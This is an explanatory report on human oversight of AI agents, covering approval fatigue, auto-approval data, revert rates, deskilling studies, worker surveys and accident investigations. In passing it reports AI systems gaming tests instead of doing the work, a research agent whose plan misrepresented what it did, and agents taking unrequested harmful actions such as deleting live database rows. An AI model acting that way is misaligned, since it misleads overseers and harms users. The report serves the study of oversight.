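Supervisors can catch more of an agent's errors if it asks permission less often, and only for actions that matter. Suppose an agent makes 120 requests during a job, and a careful person would refuse three. If the permission settings automatically allow 100 harmless actions, such as reading the fuel database, the supervisor sees only 20 requests. The three bad ones are now 15% of the requests she sees instead of 2.5%, and she has six times as long for each. The risk is that an automatically allowed action turns out to be harmful. For instance, reading a confidential contract changes nothing on the computer, but the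 agent might later quote it in an email.

### What experts recommend for organisations

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. They say the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood, so their proposals are informed recommendations rather than results of a trial of the framework.

They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It can aim at three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, a person finds inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person corrects wrong output and leaves right output alone well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either could separately. By this standard, forcing people to think helped with error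 detection in the meal experiment but brought no clear progress towards synergy.

The framework calls for organisations to assign oversight explicitly, train people for it, and give them enough time and clear responsibilities. It also suggests that two technical features, explanations and information about uncertainty, may be necessary for good oversight. The experiments support this only under some conditions, since explanations that were slow to check sometimes made people worse at catching errors.

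The table separates the remedies by the kind of support described here.

| Remedy | Support | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Tested: helped when they made checking cheap | Can make wrong answers more persuasive |
| Thinking or answering first | Tested: more errors caught | Time, and some right advice rejected |
| Confidence displays | Tested: no clear gain over an explanation alone | Confident mistakes get through |
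| Accountability | Tested, but mostly through people's ratings of themselves | A second person's time |
| Lower workload | Tested indirectly | More staff or less output |
| Planted errors | Practice in baggage screening; an economic model for AI output | Time and possible false alarms |
| Second AI reviewer | Calculation | Shared errors and false flags |
| Fewer approval requests | Calculation | Harm from actions allowed automatically |
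| Rotation and review points | Recommended | Lost context |
| Several layers of oversight | Recommended | Staff and coordination |

The last row contains the framework's most distinctive proposal. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or how people work with it. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, while a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's performance over many cases. The framework also includes a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

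At the freight company, the analyst would correct a wrong exchange rate in this month's report. Someone else would notice that four analysts had corrected the same mistake since the last update, and would change the agent's instructions or tell everyone where to look for it. That person wouldn't need to be unusually vigilant, but the analysts would have to record what they find.

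## What usage records and field studies show

Outside the laboratory, people supervise the same agent for months on work that matters to them, and nobody plants errors for them to find. The companies that sell agents can count what these people click. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. But a log of approvals looks the same whether people studied every command or none of them, and unnoticed errors usually leave no trace in it. Anthropic also earns money when customers give its agents more work, which is a reason to trust its counts more than its interpretations of them.

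### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code used to ask permission before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people stopped it in around 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

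Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as a change in how users supervise the agent, though it may look like growing complacency. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions count against the idea that users simply become complacent, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But they are limited evidence of careful supervision, because users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error, such as the agent being slow. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 14% from users who had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

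Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. The default setting required newcomers to approve every action, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start, and those who disliked letting it work on its own may have stopped using it well before they reached 750 sessions.

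Among Anthropic's staff, however, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's classification of the sessions. If that classification is roughly right, staff probably intervened less because the agent needed it less.

To tell which reading is right, researchers would have to know which turns contained a mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 turns do, that newcomers interrupt 50 turns, 20 of them because of a mistake, and that experienced users interrupt 90. The experienced users' interruption rate is 9% however many of those interruptions respond to a mistake. If 50 do, experienced users stop half of the agent's mistakes and have become much better supervisors. If only 15 do, they stop fewer mistakes than newcomers and mostly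 interrupt for other reasons.

Researchers would also need to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty, and count the mistakes those people catch when they review the finished work. A user who lets an agent run for ten minutes and then tests the result thoroughly may catch more mistakes than one who approves 40 commands along the way. Researchers could plant harmless errors to have known mistakes to check for.

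Anthropic also examined actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes misclassified them as involving a human. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people tend to be least involved in the long jobs where an early mistake can spread furthest. But only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so people could usually still undo a mistake they noticed later.

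### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic suggests that many people approve permission requests reflexively, but the 97% approval rate alone can't establish this. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a supervisor who reads every word will still approve 99% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that people do push back on some questions. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

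Many users had reduced the number of permission requests they saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

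This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue in people who supervise an agent. It probably overstates the problem among real users, because the testers worked in a special environment where a destructive command couldn't damage anything of theirs. A programmer with a live database has more reason to read each request. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and most still approved the command. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who approve quickly get there sooner.

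From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where a second automated system checks each action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous, the figure was 2.4%. These percentages are hard to interpret because users chose the mode themselves and only flagged sessions were counted. They do confirm that seriously harmful actions happen in sessions where a person is supposed to approve what the agent does.

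Anthropic published these findings to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers from 14 August. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant requests. But he points out that the remaining 11% would still have gone through.

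In February, Anthropic took growing auto-approval as a sign that people had come to trust the agent and supervise it in another way, and advised policymakers against requiring human approval for every action. In August, it took people's approval of nearly every request as a sign that approval requests don't work. Both conclusions favor interrupting the agent less, which suits the company. They may still be right, and the experiment with paid testers is fairly good evidence for the second. But neither publication shows that people who stop approving individual steps make up for it by checking the result.

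### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 16 October 2026, studied the company's own workforce using employment and usage records, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. It found that by August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of all agents and their helpers. On that basis, the average employee who used agents was responsible for about 240 hours of agent work a week. This doesn't mean that the agents did six times as much useful work.

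Nobody can watch 240 hours of work in a 40-hour week, and even reading the results may not be practical. Wilmers and colleagues write that for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced "would take half their work week", or about 20 hours. Diario TI's account of the study gives a similar figure, more than half a working week, but Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports more than half a working day per week, or about four hours.

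Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains that the researchers calculated that figure from the average amount of text that agents produced per session. Nobody timed employees as they read, and the figure doesn't show how much they read or should have read. But if the freight analyst has 20 hours of text and five hours to check it, she can read only a quarter of it, and whether she picks the right quarter depends on how well she knows where the agent fails.

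TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that the agents spent around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. People may have been carefully reading what the agent had done, but they could equally have been in a meeting, at lunch or busy with another agent. If someone runs five agents and each waits 80% of the time, on average one is working while the other four wait for that person. One engineer in the study compared supervising agents to looking after several children who each demand equal attention.

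Hochstein, a software engineer who studies how complex systems fail, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Treating idle time as waste could harm supervision, because the quickest way to shorten an agent's wait is to answer it without reading what it wrote.

Employees have begun to do what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. That work includes writing instructions and coordinating several agents as well as reviewing results, so checking may have grown by much less than the total. The figures are shares of sessions, not of working hours,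 and they exclude checking done outside Claude.

People may now be doing some of the checking by talking to each other. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. According to Infobae, the company attributed the increase to a need to confirm, face to face, decisions that one person used to make alone. People in a meeting can catch a bad plan, but they are unlikely to catch a wrong figure inside a document unless someone has read that page beforehand.

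Anthropic's staff are a poor sample of office workers. They know the technology unusually well, can ask the people who built it, and work for a company that encourages its use. This should make them better than most at judging what to check, though they may also be more inclined to trust the product. The amount of text they face is a better guide to what other workplaces can expect than how they cope with it.

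### What a flat revert rate can hide

If supervisors were missing many more errors, some of the damage should appear later, and it might be visible in the records that software teams keep. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. If the change turns out to be bad, the team can undo it, which is called reverting.

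In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline in a study of 802 developers. The share that teams merged and the share they later reverted both stayed flat. The Anthropic study had similar results. Code changes per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Diario TI reports that the researchers found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion.

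These results are good evidence that developers were not merging large amounts of code that visibly broke things, since their colleagues would then have had to revert a larger share of changes. But a constant revert rate with 2.09 times as many changes still means about twice as many reverts for each developer, and probably about twice as many bad changes reaching users before anyone reverts them.

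A team can revert only the errors that someone has found. The share of changes it reverts depends on how many contain a serious error, how many of those errors reviewers miss, and how many of the missed errors someone later finds and undoes. If reviewers miss more errors but people later find a smaller share of them, the rate can stay the same. The figures in the table are invented, except for the growth in volume, and assume that when a reviewer catches an error, programmers fix it before merging the change.

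| | Before | More volume, same care | More volume, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,090 | 2,090 |
| Changes with a serious error (10%) | 100 | 209 | 209 |
| Share of errors reviewers miss | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 84 | 167 |
| Share of those that someone finds and reverts | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reverted changes | 20 (2%) | 42 (2%) | 42 (2%) |

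In the last column, reviewers miss twice as large a share of errors as before, and four times as many errors get through, yet the revert rate is still 2%. A busy team may plausibly find a smaller share of the errors after the merge, because the people who would find them often now have twice as much to review. A programmer may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially if an agent can write the repair in a minute. Some faults, such as security holes, may stay undiscovered for years.

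The flat merge rate is just as ambiguous. Reviewers may accept the same share of requests because the work is as good as before, or because they have lowered their standards to keep up. A team could find out by having someone carefully review random samples of changes merged before and after it adopted agents, without telling that person which are which. The share of changes with errors in each sample would show how often reviewers had let errors through.

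The Anthropic researchers also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who didn't. Output rose sharply among the adopters, but engineers with ambitious projects had more reason to adopt, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper cited by Diario TI, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Successive AI tools were associated with 240% more code changes but only 30% more published releases. Review may be holding back the rest, or much of the additional code may never have been worth releasing. If that code is never released, its errors do less harm than one would expect from the amount written.

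The freight company has nothing like a revert log. If the analyst sends out a report with a wrong figure, the only record may be an email from the finance director, if he notices the error.

### Knowing the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to see whether people do better with an agent when they know the subject of the task. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This fits the August figures, in which people often rejected plans but almost never rejected single actions. This division of decisions can let errors in the details go unnoticed. For example, which day's exchange rate to use looks like a question of method, so the agent may choose one without asking, even though the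 choice changes the fuel total.

Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, regardless of profession, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if she specified the right reconciliation rules and caught a case the program mishandled. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

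| Outcome | Novice sessions | Sessions with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind and estimated value, from the same month, on the same subject and by people in similar occupations. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

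The encouraging interpretation for the analyst is that knowing freight matters more than knowing programming. The recovery figures are the most relevant to supervision, because people who knew the subject were more likely to reach their goal after something went wrong. This agrees with the experiments in which experience partly protected doctors from wrong advice.

The main weakness is that Claude judged users' expertise and much of the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. The same person may therefore look more knowledgeable in a session that goes smoothly than in one that goes badly, which would link expertise to success even if knowledge made no difference. An independent test of users' knowledge beforehand would solve this problem.

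Output can also contain errors when a session is classed as a verified success. If the user overlooks a wrong total and thanks the agent for a perfect report, her confirmation can count as evidence of success. Experts have more to check, because each of their instructions set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in novice sessions. They may direct the agent better but still leave more of its text unread.

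### Does the ability to check wear away?

If supervision depends on knowing the subject, it matters whether people keep that knowledge once an AI does the work. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that they would lose it for lack of practice. The best-known measurement comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examining the large bowel with a camera and removing adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

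Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. After it was introduced, the doctors used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

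Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). Their detection rate without the AI therefore fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used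 the AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

With the AI switched on, detection was about 25%, which was also lower than before the AI was introduced. The patients or the working conditions may have changed, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully, with or without the system's help.

If the AI did cause the decline, a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. Doctors who get used to a system that draws a box around each suspicious spot may scan the rest of the screen less actively, even on days when they work without it. A habit like this might disappear after a few weeks without the system, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Budzyń and colleagues didn't follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

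The study measured how well doctors find adenomas on their own, not how often they notice that the AI has missed one. The two abilities are closely related for doctors, because they catch the AI's omissions by spotting growths it hasn't marked. They are less closely related for the analyst, who could forget how to build the fuel report in a spreadsheet and still be able to compare its totals with the invoices.

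People who learn their job with an AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial, which avoids most of the problems of the Polish study. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

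The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work), which is close to what a supervisor of a coding agent has to do. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which probably taught them how the library fails.

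The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who handed it the whole task scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it to explain the code or answer questions about concepts scored 65% or more. But only a few people used it in each way, and participants chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable programmers who would have scored well anyway.

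Participants took the quiz right after a session of about an hour, so the trial measured what they had learned by then, not what they would know after a year of work. Programmers who kept using the library with AI might catch up, or they might keep delegating the parts they never understood. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. The result is unwelcome for the company, so commercial bias is a smaller worry here than in the studies of Claude Code.

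The two studies suggest different risks for the freight company's analyst and her successor. The analyst built fuel reports by hand for years, so her main risk is that she stops looking closely at the agent's reports. She may be able to recover the habit by occasionally rebuilding a route's total herself. Her successor would never have formed that habit, and may need to compile the report by hand for a few months before taking over supervision of the agent.

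## What workers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers have to ask workers why they approved an action, and whether they like a job that consists largely of approving things, because a log of approvals doesn't show either. Workers can also describe how their work has changed, how they decide what to check and who gets blamed for mistakes, but they can't say how many errors they missed because they don't know about them.

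### How many people supervise AI

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 11,749 people in 14 markets for *AI at Work* (2026). In the published slides, 47% agreed with an item labelled "Roles shifted toward managing and directing AI", 30% disagreed and 23% were neutral. BCG's press release (2026) makes the stronger claim that 47% spend more time managing and directing AI "than doing the work itself". An Argentine news article, MDZ's *El trabajo extra que llegó con la inteligencia artificial*, makes a milder claim, that people spend more time directing AI than doing some of their usual tasks.

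If the freight analyst used her agent for only one afternoon a month, she could still truthfully agree that her role has shifted, but not that she spends more time directing the agent than working. The slides give only a short label for the question, and that label supports only the weaker claim that roles have shifted.

The 47% also comes from an unusual group. About two-thirds of the respondents were managers or leaders, and all worked at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Among BCG's American respondents without managerial duties, 62% used AI at least several times a week. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026 and found that 28% used it that often. BCG ran the survey itself and names no outside sponsor. Its report recommends that companies reorganise around AI, and BCG sells advice on doing so.

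A smaller survey with a better sample found less delegation. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed US adults from a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses. One in five said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. But AI rarely did a whole task. Only 10% of people who design software said it did all or nearly all of that work, and the share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks in the survey.

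Those workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and substantially reworked only 5%. The outputs may have been good, or the workers may not have read them closely. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality.

Only 36% of BCG's respondents felt properly trained, the same share as in 2025, while 88% expected to need major new skills within five years. Half of the regular AI users who had heard of agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. BCG's figures don't separate training in using a tool from training in checking it, so a rise in the share who feel properly trained wouldn't necessarily mean better supervision.

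### Redoing other people's AI work

In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), 45% of 2,078 American workers said they had fixed or redone a coworker's work that relied too heavily on AI. Founder Reports is a business website that earns affiliate advertising fees, and it names no outside sponsor for the survey. It recruited the workers in April 2026 through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants.

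News reports usually say that 57% of managers have had to fix a coworker's AI-generated work, but that figure includes everyone from managers up to chief executives. The accompanying press release, *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker's AI-Generated Work* (2026), gives 53% for managers alone and 38% for staff who manage nobody. It also reports that only 7% of all respondents fixed such work regularly, while 22% had done it a few times and 16% once or twice.

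Managers may report more of this because they see more of other people's work. If one piece in 20 needs redoing, someone who receives nine pieces has a 37% chance of getting at least one bad one, and someone who receives 16 has a 56% chance. This difference in volume alone would produce a gap about as large as the one in the survey.

The survey also counts only errors that somebody caught, so it can't distinguish good supervisors from poor ones. Two managers who each corrected five reports last month would give the same answer, even if one had received six faulty reports and the other 50.

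Other polls find that poor AI-made work is common, though companies with something to sell ran several of them. In *AI Slop Crisis* (2026), Resume.org, which offers an AI résumé builder, reports that 59% of the US managers it surveyed had spent extra time correcting or redoing tasks affected by AI. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* describes a survey by Workday, which sells an alternative to the "one-size-fits-all" tools it blames. University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites research by BetterUp Labs and a Stanford laboratory in which 40% of US workers had received poor AI-made work from colleagues in the past month, and each case took almost two hours to sort out.

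People may be stricter with their colleagues' AI work than with their own. In the Founder Reports survey, 77% said they reviewed a coworker's work more carefully if they knew it involved AI. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* (2026) also cites a poll of more than 2,000 Americans in which only 17% always verified information from AI. The two polls had different respondents and questions, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, many errors reach managers unchecked by the person who used the AI, who often knows the details better than the manager does.

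One manager quoted in the article, Teresa Tran of LaGrande Marketing, wrote a one-page description of what finished work should look like. Work has to match that description before her staff send it to her, and she says she now returns fewer drafts.

### How supervisors decide what to check

Surveys of this kind rarely ask how people check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu did ask, in interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers identified four shortcuts that developers use when they review an agent's work:

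- They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. One developer looks only at the plan and the result, and doesn't care what the agent does in between.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, because test results are quicker to read than code.
- They skim summaries, file lists and explanations for anything odd.
- They trust the agent on subjects they don't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

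Tests of AI systems have already shown how the first two shortcuts fail. Kirgis and colleagues' research agent planned to compare three methods but dropped two, so its plan would have misled anyone who read it as a record of what the agent did. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited METR's tests instead of doing the work. The last shortcut is riskier, because developers rely on the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but two agents can make the same error.

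Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, and this view has some merit. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which limited how far the execution could diverge from the plan. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. A developer who imagined ignoring the code altogether said people would first have to take full responsibility for the tests. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so these habits may partly reflect that company.

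A later survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), suggests that fewer people rely on tests than the interviews imply. Only 38% reported relying on automated tests to review an agent's code, while 63% compared the code with the requirements and 56% inspected the changed lines. Only 2% said that reviewing an agent's code was generally not challenging.

But people may report the checks they think they should make. In the same survey, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command had that protection, and most of them approved the command anyway.

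### Delegating what is easy to check

Some workers make AI output easier to check by choosing carefully what to delegate. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks that were self-contained, boring, low-stakes, or much quicker to check than to do. Most kept strategy and design decisions for themselves.

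Workers disagreed about whether to use Claude on unfamiliar subjects. Some used it mainly for these, provided the task looked simple, while others used it only where they could follow everything it did. The second group has the better argument on catching errors, since it takes some knowledge of a subject to tell that a task is simple. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior might have, and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

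Several engineers worried that using Claude might erode the coding skills they need to supervise it, a problem Anthropic calls the paradox of supervision. Some therefore did an occasional task by hand. Others thought they could relearn the skills if they needed them.

The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents were judging their employer's product. Half of them had responded to general announcements, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. People can also be wrong about things they experience directly. Anthropic cites METR research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

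### Confidence and other people's complacency

People's reports about their own thinking have the same problem. According to the software company Atlassian's blog, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for Microsoft Research in 2025 about 936 real uses of AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more.

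Both overreliance and good judgement would produce this pattern. An analyst who has learned that her agent copies figures accurately will, with good reason, be confident in its copying and think less about it. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed to know which of the 936 outputs were wrong. Confident people may also just rate their own thinking more highly.

People may notice complacency more easily in others than in themselves. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer care professionals and one developer of medical AI for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. A few had noticed colleagues accepting the AI's findings over their own judgement, or clicking through because it was easier than verifying. Another said that, in their own case, blind trust "won't happen". Some described how clinicians begin by distrusting a tool and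 gradually become uneasy about any scan it hasn't examined.

These clinicians wanted better training to prevent this, but sessions on a particular tool typically lasted an hour or two, and some people were too busy to attend. They also proposed that doctors do a set amount of work without AI, and that younger doctors redo some of the AI's work themselves. That would give them practice, and comparing their results with the AI's might also show them where it fails.

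### Pay and blame

Many supervisors have taken on this work without a promotion. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, which draws on Business Insider reporting, describes employees who, with no raise or new title, instruct agents, review their output and answer for whatever the company publishes or sells. MDZ makes the same claim more cautiously. Neither gives wage figures. Workday's finding that 89% of organisations have updated fewer than half of their job roles for AI suggests that job descriptions lag behind the work, but it isn't evidence about pay.

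If pay has in fact stayed the same, Bastani and Cachon's model predicts less careful checking as the tools improve.

The clinicians mostly accepted the blame for mistakes. One told Khumalo and Alaqra that an error in a patient's report is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Several saw no problem with this because doctors verify the results and make the final decision. That is fair when the check is manageable, as when a tool outlines an organ badly and a specialist can see the mistake and redraw it.

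Programmers may have far more code to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews in which one participant said that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading that much code at an assumed 400 lines an hour would take 25 to 50 hours, so whoever approves the changes is responsible for code they probably haven't read.

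Making someone answerable may encourage careful checking, but a supervisor with no time to check can only refuse to sign off, if she has the authority, or take the risk. Nearly half of the regular AI users BCG asked about AI agents ranked accountability among their top three concerns for the next few years.

### Status

Managers can also lose trust in employees who use AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the quality of the work. They trusted the employee 68% of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had.

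In the Founder Reports survey, 43% of workers trusted a coworker's output less when they knew AI was involved, and 20% trusted it more. Some suspicion is reasonable, given how AI systems fail. But employees who expect to lose trust have a reason to hide the AI's part in a report, and if they do, the reviewer won't know to check the sources or look for a mistaken premise.

### Better work or duller work

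Some people consider supervising more skilled and more satisfying than the work it replaced. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) supports this view with observations of 13 developers and survey answers from 99, all with at least three years' experience. The developers generally enjoyed working with agents. They planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time, and kept complex tasks and core business logic for themselves, but they did not always read the code the agents wrote.

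BCG also found that 67% of regular AI users enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, and 41% reported more mental strain. Those answers cover every use of AI, so someone who likes faster web searches counts as much as someone who directs agents. Enjoyment is also a poor sign of careful checking, as the meal experiment suggested.

Anthropic's engineers were divided over the change. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called it "the end of an era". Another found they enjoyed the results of programming more than writing the code. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux, told Business Insider that agents had helped her build her own company, but that she now put more effort into coordination than engineering. She finds agents more demanding to oversee than people. A research grant writer reports in an essay for Social Europe that some programmers on a friend's teams now call their job boring.

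A likely reason for the disagreement is that some supervisors choose what to delegate and others don't. Anthropic's engineers said 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. They could delegate the dull parts and keep the design. Someone whose employer assigns them 200 AI-written summaries a day may be left with only the checking.

People with less power at work seem less hopeful. In BCG's survey, 77% of leaders said they enjoyed their work more, compared with 57% of staff without managerial duties. In an Ipsos poll from June 2026, published by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, more than one in five US workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to make their jobs harder or less fulfilling. Neither survey covered who decides which tasks go to the AI, so it is a guess that control over this decision explains the difference.

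## Accidents and errors that a supervisor let through

Some errors that supervisors miss are discovered later, because someone dies, a judge can't find a cited court decision, or a newspaper has to apologise. Investigators, courts and reporters then work out what the supervisor knew and did, in more detail than a survey or a usage log can give. Their accounts help distinguish supervisors who didn't know how a tool fails from those who knew but lacked the time, attention or power to stop the failure.

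### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates transport accidents.

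The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

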